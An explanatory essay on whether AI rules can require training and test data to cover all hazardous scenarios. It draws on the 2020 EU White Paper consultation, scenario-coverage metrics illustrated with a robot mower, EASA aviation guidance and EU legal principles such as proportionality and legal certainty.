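# How far AI rules can require training and test data to cover dangerous situations

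## The 2020 European proposal and the replies to it

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from examples, and their developers test them on further examples. A system may act unpredictably in a situation unlike any of these examples, and if the situation is dangerous, someone may get hurt. Legislators have therefore considered whether to require developers to include dangerous situations in their data, and how many. In February 2020 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), suggested an ambitious requirement that training data cover all scenarios relevant to avoiding danger. The German government replied that people can only anticipate recognisable and realistic risks, and that the requirement should perhaps be limited to those. Anyone who drafts a rule on AI data or testing has to choose between these two scopes.

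### Training data, test data and risk

The developer of a robot lawnmower that uses a camera to avoid obstacles might collect many thousands of pictures of gardens and have people label each one to show whether the mower should drive on or stop. These labelled pictures are the training data, the examples from which a model learns. The model is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. A training program goes through all the pictures many times, comparing the model's answer for each with the person's label and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The model eventually sorts the pictures well, although nobody has written rules for particular obstacles, such as hedgehogs. What it does when the mower meets a hedgehog depends on what the pictures happened to contain and on how far the patterns in them carry over to new cases.

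A high score on those same pictures doesn't show that the mower can recognise hedgehogs elsewhere. If the developer photographed every hedgehog on one clover lawn, the mower may have learned to stop for clover. Developers therefore set aside some examples, called test data or evaluation data, and use them only to measure how the finished system behaves. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training pictures, but not a gap that both sets share. If the developer took every picture on dry summer afternoons, the test score will be excellent even though the mower has never been tested at dusk.

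A scenario is a described course of events that a system may meet, including the surroundings, the actors and what they do. For the mower, one scenario is that a small child crawls out from behind a hedge at dusk, on wet grass, two metres ahead. The hazard is the source of possible harm, here the spinning blade, and the scenario is hazardous because the mower's behaviour in it could lead to harm. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. The child can crawl out even if the developer never listed that scenario, and a hazardous scenario that nobody has yet identified for a system is called unknown.

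### The Commission's sentence

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020, was a non-binding discussion document that set out options for a law. The Commission wanted most new obligations to apply only to "high-risk" AI, meaning AI used in a sector where significant risks are to be expected, such as healthcare or transport, and in a way that is likely to create such risks. As exceptions, a few uses, such as recruitment, would count as high-risk in any sector. A driverless bus would have met the definition, though a garden mower might well have fallen outside it.

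The European Commission listed several kinds of possible requirement for high-risk AI systems, starting with training data. The training data requirements would aim to provide "reasonable assurances" that people could later use the AI-enabled product or service safely. One example was a rule that training data be "sufficiently broad and cover all relevant scenarios needed to avoid dangerous situations".

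On a strict reading, this is a full-coverage duty, a legal duty to cover every relevant hazardous scenario. But the surrounding wording is softer. It requires only reasonable assurance, so some danger may remain, and "sufficiently" leaves the breadth of the data to judgement. The Commission also presented the whole rule as an example of what a legislator "could" envisage.

How strict the duty is depends mostly on the word "relevant", which narrows "all" by an unspecified amount. If a scenario is relevant whenever it turns out to matter for safety, the duty covers scenarios that nobody had identified, and a developer may learn of a breach only through an accident. The duty is much milder, and already close to what Germany would propose, if a scenario is relevant only when a careful analysis would have identified it. The Commission did not choose between these readings, but it promised to specify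 the requirements further so that everyone who had to comply would have a clear benchmark.

The sentence also applies the demand for scenarios only to training data. Test data come up lower on the same page, under record-keeping, where developers would keep accurate records of the data they used to train and test a system, including how they selected them. Taken literally, the coverage rule would allow a developer to train the mower on dusk scenes without ever testing it on one. The Commission probably did not intend this, since it also envisaged a conformity assessment, an official check before a high-risk product reaches the market, which could include testing.

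In discussing human oversight, the Commission also gave the example of a driverless car that stops operating when low visibility makes its sensors less reliable. A system that avoids a dangerous situation in this way has less need of data about it. The car would need fewer training pictures of thick fog, for example, provided that it could detect the fog. Several of the replies returned to this idea.

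### The German reply

The European Commission first invited comments until 19 May 2020, then extended the consultation to 14 June. Its final report, *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020), lists 1,215 contributions to the online survey and slightly more than 400 position papers. Between 83 and 91 per cent of respondents rated each proposed requirement as important or very important. The survey asked about broad headings such as data quality, so these figures show support for rules on data in general but give little evidence about the demand for "all relevant scenarios". In their written answers, respondents commonly asked for clear definitions and legal clarity.

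Germany's federal government, the Bundesregierung, replied with a long statement in German. The statement is undated, but the press had reported on it by 1 July, when Global Government Forum's *Germany urges tightening of draft European AI regs* (2020) said the government found the Commission's plans too weak. In the statement, the Bundesregierung doubted that existing law was enough for AI below the "high-risk" level. It wanted more than two risk classes, graded by the size and probability of the damage, as well as a register of high-risk systems and a duty to report accidents and incidents. Its objection to the scenario rule was therefore not part of a general resistance to regulation.

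On data, too, it began by welcoming binding requirements for training data and arguing that, for consistency, the EU should consider requirements for test and evaluation data as well. It added that whether a data set is good enough always depends on the purpose of the system and the environment in which people will use it.

The German government restated the Commission's example as if it already applied to training, test and evaluation data, all of which would have to cover every scenario relevant to avoiding dangerous situations. It left out the phrases "reasonable assurances" and "sufficiently broad". The duty it criticised was therefore wider and somewhat harder to meet than the one the Commission had sketched.

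The government objected in one sentence that people can only ever reckon with "erkennbaren und realistischen Risiken", recognisable and realistic risks. It concluded that it "could" therefore be appropriate to specify that developers need to cover only recognisable and realistic scenarios. The German word *erkennbar* covers risks that can be recognised, not only those that have been (*erkannt*). On the natural reading, a developer could not plead ignorance of a danger that they would have found by looking.

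The German government's reason, that human foresight is limited, supports the limit to recognisable scenarios better than the limit to realistic ones. Nobody can deliberately collect pictures of a scenario that no one can think of, although broad data may still contain one by luck, which is a reason to keep the Commission's word "broad". But people can recognise unrealistic dangers. The mower's developer, for example, can imagine a child asleep on the lawn at the moment when lightning disables the brake. Leaving that case out is a decision about cost and acceptable danger. It may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from the limits of human foresight, and the government offered no separate argument for it.

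A later passage of the statement concerns robustness, a system's ability to keep working properly when conditions are unusual or inputs are faulty. The Bundesregierung wrote that evaluators should, as a rule, judge robustness by realistic scenarios of use. It added that they should also be able to consider "theoretisch denkbare" (theoretically conceivable) scenarios if doing so could lead to the conclusion that an AI system should not go into use. A remote possibility that the developer may leave out of the data could therefore still keep the product off the market.

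The government did not explain how the two passages fit together, although it noted that the requirements on data and on robustness overlap. The passages could be reconciled if developers did not have to gather examples of every far-fetched event, but those who decide on deployment could still ask about one with grave consequences. The statement does not specify who may raise such an event or how grave the consequences must be.

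The Bundesregierung's comments on security also fit awkwardly with a limit tied to what is recognisable. It wrote that AI systems often sort data by different features than a human would use, which opens up attacks that people find hard to recognise. It added that classical IT security methods cannot control models with millions of adjustable numbers and as many possible inputs. The mower may mistake a striped towel for a flower bed for reasons no gardener would think of. A danger of that kind can be ordinary and still be missed by the people who draw up the list. How much the limit excludes will depend on the methods they use to search for dangers.

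### Hindsight, definitions and the whole system

In its response to the consultation, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, the Scottish Government made the point about foresight more bluntly. It wrote that it would be difficult to establish that a data set covers all potentially dangerous scenarios, because those are "typically uncovered after the event". It gave no figures for "typically", and engineers do foresee many dangers. Yet the remark takes account of time, which the German wording does not. Once a mower has injured a child at dusk, every mower manufacturer can recognise the scenario. A requirement limited to recognisable scenarios would therefore cover more with each accident, provided that manufacturers hear of one another's accidents. The incident reports that Germany wanted could serve that purpose.

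The Scottish Government had a second doubt, which would apply even if a complete list existed. It noted that apparent diversity in the training data does not guarantee that the model is fit for purpose. A developer may include a hundred pictures of children at dusk, and the mower may still fail to stop for a child at dusk. The Scottish Government concluded that regulators must examine how developers build and test a system, not only its training data. It warned that this would demand considerable skill from regulators, and that small firms have less access to large data sets and to the expertise needed to assess them.

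Keidanren, the Japanese business federation, concentrated on the wording in its *Comments on "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (10 June 2020). It agreed that broad data covering all relevant scenarios deserve consideration, but found the scope of that phrase hard to define clearly. It concluded that requirements for training data "that will guarantee the prevention of crisis" are not realistic. The Commission had asked only for reasonable assurances, so this conclusion rejects something the Commission had not proposed. The complaint about scope is sounder, because a company needs to know which scenarios count to tell whether it has complied. Keidanren also had a broader reason to object, since it thought it premature to regulate high-risk AI at all and preferred guidelines.

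Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), a group of academics from Cambridge, Valencia and Copenhagen, saw the same vagueness but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, they urged the Commission to keep the duty to use broad data and to add clear benchmarks for "all relevant scenarios" and "dangerous situations". Comparing AI with other engineering, they argued that bridge builders must meet strict requirements before they build, so it makes no sense to set looser requirements for the self-driving car that crosses the bridge. The comparison supports having a strict standard but does not specify one, and the group left the content of the benchmarks to the Commission.

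Belfield and colleagues also asked the Commission to specify how the rules would treat synthetic data, meaning artificially generated examples that supplement real ones. No responsible developer would put a child in front of a moving mower to get a picture, so the most important examples of dangerous scenarios often have to come from a simulation or a staged scene with a dummy. Whether a simulated child counts as coverage depends on how closely it resembles a real child in the mower's camera images.

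Some respondents proposed ways to prevent harm other than covering dangerous situations in the data. Keidanren wanted designers to assume that breakdowns and malfunctions will occur and to build in mechanisms for safety control. It also proposed easing the legal requirements where physical safety devices remove or reduce the risk. Belfield and colleagues suggested rules that would stop a system from operating when its inputs or outputs leave a predefined "safe" range.

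Suppose a mower has a sensor in its bumper that stops the blade at the first touch. The child at dusk may then be safe even if no training picture resembles the scene. A safe range also helps, but less reliably, because a dim picture of a child that looks like a heap of leaves may fall well within it. Someone still has to check whether the bumper works on wet grass, at full speed, against something as small and soft as an infant's hand, so the scenario has to be covered in the tests rather than in the training data. Germany's extension of the duty to test and evaluation data may therefore matter more in practice than the limit that distinguishes its reply, because a safeguard that doesn't depend on training data can only be shown to work by testing it.

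### What the replies left open

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, words its duties on data differently, but the disagreements of 2020 do not depend on one sentence's wording. Keidanren and the Cambridge-led group both found that nobody had said which scenarios "all relevant scenarios" includes. Who should list them, and what must a data set contain to cover each one? If no list can ever be complete, as the Scottish remark suggests, may a law still demand completeness, and how would a developer comply?

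The German limit needs definitions of "recognisable" and "realistic". A specialist may recognise a danger that a small manufacturer would miss, and a danger that is recognisable this year may not have been when the product went on sale. "Realistic" could refer to probability alone, or it could also cover rare events that would cause severe enough injuries. None of these respondents tried to establish how much harm comes from the scenarios that such a limit would leave out.

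## What it means for data to cover a dangerous situation

Coverage is the share of a stated set of scenarios that the data or the tests contain. If the mower's developer reports that its data cover 90 per cent of dangerous situations, nobody can check the claim until the developer specifies which situations make up the full set, how finely it distinguishes between them, and whether "cover" refers to the training data, the tests or the mower's actual behaviour. The Commission's phrase about covering "all relevant scenarios" referred to training data but left the set of situations and the level of detail open. By changing either of these, a developer can move the share from nearly 100 per cent to nearly zero with the same data.

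### Words, ranges and exact values

Engineers who test automated vehicles describe scenarios at three levels of detail, called functional, logical and concrete. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced these levels.

A functional scenario is a description in ordinary words, such as "a small child crawls out from behind a hedge at dusk". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range. For example, the child appears 0.5 to 5 metres ahead and crawls at 0.1 to 0.6 metres per second, the light is between 1 and 50 lux, and the mower drives at 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one exact value, so the child appears 2 metres ahead and crawls at 0.3 metres per second, the light is 10 lux, and the mower drives at 0.5 metres per second. Under ASAM's *6.3 Scenario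 abstraction*, part of an industry standard for describing driving scenarios, a concrete scenario that lacks even one value becomes a logical one. ASAM also places an "abstract" level between the functional and the logical, for descriptions that a computer can read but that leave most values open.

How much data or testing it takes to cover a scenario depends on the level at which the scenario is described. At the functional level, one photograph of a crawling child at dusk may be enough. The logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, because the child may appear at 2 metres, 2.01 metres or anywhere between. No data set can hold them all, so the developer has to choose a sample. A tester can cover a concrete scenario completely by running it once, but it is a tiny part of what a parent would mean by "a child at dusk". A duty to cover "scenarios" that doesn't specify the level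 is therefore either very easy or impossible to fulfil, depending on which level is meant. Legislators write in words, so their scenarios will usually be functional, and someone else will have to supply the numerical ranges.

### The operational domain

The set of scenarios also needs a boundary, which engineers take from the operational domain, the conditions of use for which they design the system. The mower's domain might be private gardens with slopes of up to 20 degrees, at temperatures between 5 and 35 degrees Celsius, by day and at dusk. Snow-covered lawns would then fall outside the set, and the developer would not need to provide examples of them.

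EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, built its 2024 guidance on machine learning around this idea. An applicant for approval describes the operational domain of the whole system, including geography and weather, and later refines it into an "operational design domain" (ODD) for the AI component alone. The ranges of the domain's parameters may depend on one another, so a mower's developer could leave out frosty grass at 30 degrees. EASA also wants the applicant's scenarios to include degraded modes, in which the system is not performing as expected. For the mower, these would include a smeared lens or a worn brake. How to write such a domain down is less settled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular language for doing so because, according to the paper, developers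 have no further guidance on these concepts.

A developer can raise its coverage by shrinking the domain. If it has no pictures taken at dusk, it can declare that the mower is for daytime use, and the gap disappears from the calculation. This is sound if the mower measures the light and switches itself off in the evening, like the Commission's driverless car that stops in poor visibility. If only the manual forbids evening mowing, some owners will do it anyway, and the child is in as much danger as before. A coverage figure is therefore of little use without evidence of what the system does at the edge of its domain.

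### Four ways to count

The simplest measure of coverage is a checklist of hazard types. An expert lists twenty hazards, such as a person in the path or a hidden drop, and the developer ticks each one for which it has an example. Eighteen ticks give 90 per cent coverage. A judge or a buyer can follow this without training. But a hazard gets the same tick whether the developer has one photograph of it or ten thousand, and the percentage depends on how the expert divides the list. If the two missing entries are "child at noon" and "child at dusk", merging them into "child" raises coverage to 18 out of 19, or about 95 per cent.

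Coverage of parameter ranges works at the logical level. The developer divides each range into intervals, called bins, and checks that each contains at least one example. This check would catch the developer who took every picture on dry summer afternoons, because the bins for dusk and wet grass would be empty. But it treats each parameter separately, so data that passes may include objects in poor light and objects at close range but no close objects in poor light.

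Combination coverage closes that gap by measuring whether values of different parameters occur together. The developer may aim to cover every possible combination, or only every pair or triple of values.

Finally, the developer can weight each scenario by how often it occurs, so that coverage becomes the share of actual use that resembles something in the data. Suppose a mower spends 90 per cent of its time on an empty lawn by day, 9 per cent on an empty lawn at dusk, 0.99 per cent near a person by day and 0.01 per cent near a child at dusk. Data that lack only the child at dusk cover 75 per cent of the four situations but 99.99 per cent of use. Data that lack only the empty lawn at dusk also cover 75 per cent of the situations, but only 91 per cent of use. By the weighted measure, the more dangerous gap is the smaller one. The measure is useful for predicting how often the mower will meet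 something unfamiliar, but it is misleading as a measure of safety unless the weights also reflect severity.

### Ten factors with five values each

Suppose the developer chooses ten factors, including the light, the state of the grass, the object ahead and the dirt on the lens, and gives each one five possible values. Each test uses one value for every factor, so covering every combination would take 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 tests. At one test a minute, day and night, that would take more than 18 years.

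With ten factors that each have five values, five tests can cover every value of every factor. The first test uses the first value of each factor, the second test uses the second value, and so on. Covering every pair of values from different factors takes more tests. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 pairs of values. One test covers 45 of them, so the developer needs at least 1,125 ÷ 45 = 25 tests.

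In fact, 25 tests are too few. With exactly 25, each pair of values would occur only once, and each single value would occur in five tests. Each of the ten values in any one test would therefore have to occur in four other tests. These would all have to be different tests, because a test that shared two values with the first would repeat a pair. This requires 40 other tests, but only 24 exist.

Mathematicians call a list of tests that contains every pair, or every triple, of values a covering array. According to the US standards institute NIST, the size of the smallest such list is generally unknown. For the mower, 45 tests are enough. The developer groups the ten factors into five couples. In the first 25 tests, both factors in a couple take the same-numbered value. Each couple then behaves like one factor, and 25 tests can cover every pair of values among five factors. Another 20 tests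 cover the unequal values within each couple, with one test for each way of giving the first factor in every couple one value and the second a different one. More refined constructions need fewer tests.

| What the tests must contain | Tests needed | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every value | 5 | A child and dusk together |
| Every pair of values | At least 26; 45 are enough | A child, dusk and wet grass together |
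| Every triple of values | At least 125 | A danger that needs four conditions at once |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | Differences within a value, and factors nobody listed |

Pairwise testing reduces nearly ten million tests to 45 and will find any failure that two conditions are enough to cause, but it can miss failures that need three. Suppose the mower recognises a crawling infant from 2 metres away at noon but from only 0.6 metres at dusk, and recognises larger objects from further away in any light. It needs 0.3 metres to stop on dry grass and 0.8 metres on wet grass. It passes tests with an infant at noon on wet grass, an infant at dusk on dry grass, and a standing adult at dusk on wet grass. These tests cover every pairing of infant, dusk and wet grass, but the mower would still hit an infant at dusk on wet grass, because it recognises the infant 0.6 metres away and needs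 0.8 metres to stop.

There are many such gaps. The ten factors have 15,000 triples of values, and one test contains 120 of them, so 45 tests contain at most 5,400, or 36 per cent. Even the full ten million tests would leave out any factor the developer hadn't thought of, such as the colour of the infant's clothes. Counting combinations cannot measure how much danger remains in these untested situations.

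### A worked case from aviation

A study of collision avoidance shows how strongly the result depends on how engineers build the set. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, examined VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. They described an encounter by five variables and divided each into bins: 100 for the difference in altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the seconds until the closest approach and nine for the system's previous advice. This gives 55,296,000 combinations.

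Stefani and colleagues then reduced the set to 192,000 combinations by merging the nine kinds of previous advice into one and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. The study treats a vertical gap of less than 100 feet as a near collision. The aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet a minute, so in the ten seconds before the closest approach it can close a vertical gap of about 533 feet. If more than about 633 feet separate the two aircraft at the start of those ten seconds, no near collision can follow. Removing such cases, and those in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, left 76,416 combinations.

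Their existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62 per cent. The low figure is unsurprising because nobody designed those simulations with coverage in mind, but it shows why coverage shouldn't be judged by the size of a data set. The method also produces a list of the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

Some of these reductions are safer than others. The limit based on climbing speed is firm, because no advice from the system can make the aircraft climb faster than it can. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is more doubtful, because a faulty system might tell a descending pilot to climb back towards the other aircraft, and a test would have to include that situation to find the fault. The other aircraft also always flies level, so even 100 per cent coverage would include no encounter in which it climbs.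 Stefani and colleagues also discuss removing combinations of negligible probability, which would require the certification authority's agreement. The same condition would suit the German proposal to leave out unrealistic scenarios, because someone other than the developer would then make the decision.

### Training data, tests and safe behaviour

However the developer counts scenarios, the training data may include a given scenario, the tests may include it, and the mower may handle it safely. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

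- **In the training data only.** The developer trains the mower on a hundred pictures of children at dusk, all in bright red jackets, and never tests it in the evening. It drives on when a child in grey appears.
- **In the tests only.** The training pictures all date from midday. A tester rolls a child-sized dummy in front of the mower at dusk, and the mower hits it. The tests now cover the scenario, and the result is a failure.
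- **Handled safely only.** The developer has neither pictures nor tests of a child at dusk, but a bumper sensor stops the blade in time. Nobody could have vouched for that beforehand.

The case where the mower hits the dummy matters most for a legislator, because a failed test still counts as coverage. If a rule requires only that tests cover dangerous situations, a developer can comply by running every required test, even if its system fails half of them. The rule also has to specify what counts as passing and what happens after a failure.

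Passing a single test is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the VerticalCAS study, a combination counts as covered as soon as one simulated encounter falls within it. Stefani and colleagues call this kind of coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. They cite an older finding that a software fault becomes visible only if a test runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the error reaches the output. The mower may stop in front of the dummy because it detected the hedge behind the dummy rather than the dummy itself. It would then pass the test, and the fault would stay hidden until a child crawled across an open lawn.

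Scarce examples must also be divided between training and testing. If the developer has ten recordings of infants at dusk and uses all ten for training, it has none left for a valid test. Extending the duty to training, test and evaluation data, as Germany wants, would therefore require more recordings or convincing artificial ones.

### How York and EASA define sufficient data

Safety researchers at the University of York have written guidance for people who must argue that a learning system is safe. Their *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data* gives the aim as "sufficient coverage of all operating scenarios in the defined operating environment". The wording resembles the Commission's in using "sufficient" to soften "all". The main improvement is the phrase "in the defined operating environment", which requires the developer to define the environment before claiming to have covered it.

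*2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, gives a more detailed version that divides sufficiency into four properties. Relevant data match the intended place of use, so pictures of German road signs are not relevant to a car for British roads. Accurate data are free of faults such as wrong labels and poor sensor readings. Balanced data contain suitable proportions of each class, judged within the data set itself. Complete data have suitable distributions and combinations of features across the domain where the system will work.

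Ashmore and colleagues call a set of animal pictures incomplete if the kind of animal is misleadingly correlated with the background. The mower's developer, for example, photographed hedgehogs only on clover. The data may include every hedgehog and every kind of lawn, but they are still incomplete because they lack the combinations that would teach the model to ignore the clover. The guidance applies to both training data and the data used to check the finished model.

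Other texts, including the AI Act, use "complete" alongside "representative", and the two requirements can conflict. Representative data resemble actual use, including how often each situation occurs. If a child is in the mower's path in one of every 100,000 pictures from normal use, a representative set of 50,000 pictures will more likely than not contain no child at all. To cover many kinds of encounter with children, a set needs a far higher proportion of such pictures than normal use would produce. Developers can meet both requirements with separate sets, one that mirrors normal use and one that concentrates on dangerous situations. If a rule applies both words to a single data set, developers have to guess which takes priority.

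Under EASA's 2024 guidance, as quoted by Stefani and colleagues, test data should cover "the whole ODD" and be both complete and representative to the "necessary level". They read this as a demand for proof that no critical gap exists. That reading is stricter than the text, since the "necessary level" may be less than full coverage, and they acknowledge that the guidance doesn't specify how to demonstrate it. The closest they found to a procedure is in a 2023 report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, which divides the domain into subspaces and checks that each contains enough examples. The report left the size of the subspaces open, and EASA and Collins judged the result of their case study by eye.

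In November 2025 EASA moved from guidance towards rules with its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the AI Act. As the agency explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would have to define an operational domain for every AI system. Their training, validation and test data would have to accurately represent the conditions in that domain, whereas the 2024 passage concerned the test data. (Validation data are examples that developers use to compare and adjust models before the final test.) Organisations would also have to keep the data sets independent of one another, so they could not use the same ten recordings in more than one set.

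None of this was binding law by the autumn of 2026. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third version of its guidance, with comments due by 12 August. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the regulatory proposal had closed in March, the agency had not yet answered them, and a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

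In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested questions for regulators to ask applicants. One was whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", where an edge case is a situation at the limits of what the system can handle. The question sets no minimum number of tests for each kind of condition. An applicant could answer yes with three well-chosen tests or with the 76,416 combinations in the VerticalCAS study, and the regulator would have to decide which answer to accept.

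## Whether the law may demand full coverage

A legal duty to cover every relevant hazardous scenario may look like a duty that nobody can fulfil. The German government's remark about the limits of human foresight suggests an argument against such a duty:

1. The law should not demand the impossible.
2. Nobody can list every relevant hazardous scenario or know that a list is complete.
3. A full-coverage duty is therefore unfair or void, and the legislator must narrow it.

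The argument defeats one version of the duty, but it leaves more room for strict rules than it first appears to.

### Laws that nobody can obey

The idea that nobody has a duty to do the impossible goes back to Roman law. Its best-known modern defender is the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller described eight ways a ruler can fail to make proper law, including keeping the rules secret, applying them to past conduct, changing them too often and requiring the impossible. Law should guide people's conduct, and it cannot do so if they do not know a rule or cannot obey it.

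The legal philosopher John Gardner accepted this ideal, but pointed out in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law* (2014) that a rule with one of these defects is still a legal rule, only a deficient one. Fuller's principle could therefore be a reason to call a full-coverage duty a bad law, but not to treat it as void. A court could strike the duty down only if it breached a higher rule. In EU law, that would most likely be the principle of proportionality or legal certainty.

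### Proportionality and legal certainty

Proportionality limits the burdens a law may impose. In *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte Fedesa* (1990), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that under this principle a ban must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. If several appropriate measures are available, the legislator must choose the least onerous, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim.

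The case concerned a ban on giving farm animals five hormones. Opponents of the ban, including manufacturers of animal medicines, argued that it was impossible to apply in practice and would create a black market. The Court replied that even if the natural hormones in all meat hid the banned ones from tests, inspectors could use other controls. In farm policy, it would overturn a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". It added that the aims were important enough to justify even substantial losses for some traders.

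The opponents in *Fedesa* argued that the ban was impossible to enforce. A farmer could still obey it by not giving the hormones, whereas a developer who must cover every dangerous scenario may fail however hard it tries. *Fedesa* therefore shows that the Court tolerates some expensive rules, but it does not show how the Court would treat a rule that nobody can obey. In 1991 the Court found a flat-rate charge on imported preserved mushrooms unlawful because it reflected the cost of top-grade mushrooms and was out of proportion for importers of lower grades. A coverage duty might be unlawful for a similar reason if it imposed the same huge test programme on every high-risk system, however little harm the system could do.

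Legal certainty requires rules to be clear and precise enough for people to know their obligations and act accordingly. In *Intertanko*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2008) examined a directive that required member states to punish polluting discharges from ships caused by "serious negligence". Shipping organisations challenged the directive, complaining that it did not define the term. The Court upheld it, partly because such a test has to apply to situations that are "impossible to envisage in advance", which no legislator could list in full. Every member state's law also already used the concept of negligence, meaning a breach of a duty of care.

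Both sides of the dispute over coverage can rely on this ruling. The Court accepted that a law may govern situations that nobody can list. But it defined serious negligence as an obvious breach of a duty that the person "should have and could have complied with". A strict full-coverage duty applies even when the developer could not have complied, and "all relevant scenarios" has no settled meaning in national law.

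A rule can also fail the test of legal certainty. In 1996 the Court of Justice held that an old customs regulation no longer applied to imports after a certain date, because the Commission had not adapted it to a new classification of goods and traders could no longer determine its precise scope. A coverage duty that does not specify the scenarios would be open to the same objection. Legal certainty is probably a greater obstacle to such a duty than proportionality, because a court can more easily accept a costly rule than one whose requirements nobody knows.

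### Strict liability

The law sometimes holds people responsible for outcomes they could not have prevented by taking care. Under strict liability, as CALI's *Introduction to Strict Liability* explains, an injured person needs to prove only that the defendant's action caused the harm, not that the defendant was at fault. A demolition company may have to pay for a neighbour's broken windows even if it took every precaution. If that is acceptable, the fact that a developer could not have done better no longer seems a good objection to requiring full coverage.

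Fuller thought that strict liability demanded the impossible. Gardner disagreed, because people can nearly always avoid the harm. Someone whose explosion kills a bystander, for instance, could have bought less dynamite. But no precaution at the time of the blast can guarantee that they will escape liability. Gardner considered this lack of assurance a real defect in a rule that should guide people, but a less serious one in disputes over compensation than in criminal law. If a demolition company doesn't pay for a neighbour's broken windows, the neighbour has to, whereas nobody has to pay a fine that a criminal court decides not to impose.

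Another defence of strict liability appeals to fairness. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, proposed judging liability by the risks the two parties impose on each other. A robot mower endangers a crawling child far more than the child endangers the mower's owner or manufacturer, which is a reason for them to bear the cost of an injury.

These arguments support making the manufacturer compensate an injured child, but they give much weaker support to a full-coverage duty. A manufacturer would breach that duty through a gap in its data, before anyone was hurt, and the sanction would probably be a fine rather than compensation. Breaches could also be far more common than liability for harm. Most careful demolition companies never break a window, so they owe no compensation, but on the strictest reading of the duty, almost every developer would be in breach from the first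 day of sales.

### Duties of result and duties of conduct

Lawyers distinguish duties of result, which require a specific outcome, from duties of conduct, which require reasonable effort, often called due diligence (Roma Tre University, 2025). Climate law contains both. According to *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change*, the Kyoto Protocol imposed a duty of result by capping certain states' greenhouse gas emissions. The general duty of states not to cause significant harm across their borders is better understood as a duty of conduct.

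The distinction affects what each side has to prove. Under a duty of result, the complaining party only has to show that the required outcome was not achieved. The other party can usually escape liability only by proving that an unforeseeable event beyond its control was to blame. Under a duty of conduct, the question is whether the other party took proper care. *Mapping out due diligence in regional human rights law* (2024) gives a reason for choosing the milder duty of conduct: states must make an effort to protect people's human rights against private wrongdoers, but guaranteeing success would be a disproportionate burden.

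A rule may require the mower's tests to contain every hazardous scenario, which is a duty of result, or require the developer to search carefully for hazardous scenarios and test those it finds, which is a duty of conduct. The wording may not make clear which kind the legislator intended, as a dispute over workplace safety shows. An EU directive of 1989 obliges employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". British law required this only "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the Commission sued. The United Kingdom replied that its clause was narrow, because an employer relying on it had to show that the money, time or trouble needed to prevent a risk was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

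In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's action. The Commission conceded that the directive did not require a risk-free workplace, but insisted that the employer remained responsible if an accident happened. The Court found that the directive did not impose liability without fault, and that the Commission had failed to show how the British clause breached the employer's duty.

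The ruling is narrow because it turned largely on what the Commission had failed to prove. Still, it left in place both a duty written in absolute terms and a national limit based on reasonable effort. During the negotiations, the British and Irish delegations had asked for a "reasonably practicable" clause in the directive itself, because courts in common-law countries have to read statutes literally. A legislator who writes "all relevant scenarios" and expects courts to soften it therefore risks a literal reading.

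### Why nobody can complete the list

A complete list of scenarios can be easy to write. "Someone is in the mower's path" and "nobody is in the mower's path" together cover every situation, but they give a tester almost no guidance. The claim that nobody can list every scenario is plausible only for lists detailed enough to be useful, and writing such a list involves three separate difficulties.

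One difficulty is the number of combinations, which reached nearly ten million for the mower with only ten factors. Testing them all may be impractical, but the list is finite once someone has fixed the factors and the size of the steps between values, and faster simulations can cover more of it. The word "relevant" also shortens the list if it excludes combinations that cannot affect safety. The developer can ignore the colour of the owner's front door, for example. But it needs a good reason for each exclusion, because conditions that are harmless in pairs may be dangerous together, as the example of the infant on wet grass at dusk showed.

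New dangers can also appear after a product goes on sale. Suppose that two years after the mower's release, many gardeners start leaving part of the lawn uncut in spring, and the long grass can now hide a crawling child. The developer's data may have been excellent for the gardens of its time. Requiring "relevant" data does not settle whether the data must cover this danger unless the law also sets a date for judging relevance. If only the gardens known at the time of sale count, the developer can comply, but the child in the long grass is unprotected. If the duty continues after the sale, the developer has to keep watching how people use their gardens and update mowers it has already sold.

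The third difficulty is that nobody has thought of some kinds of event. Describing such an event would put it on the list, so any example has to be one that was once overlooked, like the following invented accident. Suppose the mower detects obstacles with an infrared beam, and a neighbour buys the same model. The two beams interfere, and both mowers drive on when they should stop. Before the first accident, a list without this scenario looks just as complete as a list with it. More computing power would not help a developer who had never thought of putting two mowers side by side. For the same reason, nobody can be certain that a detailed list is complete, however long it is.

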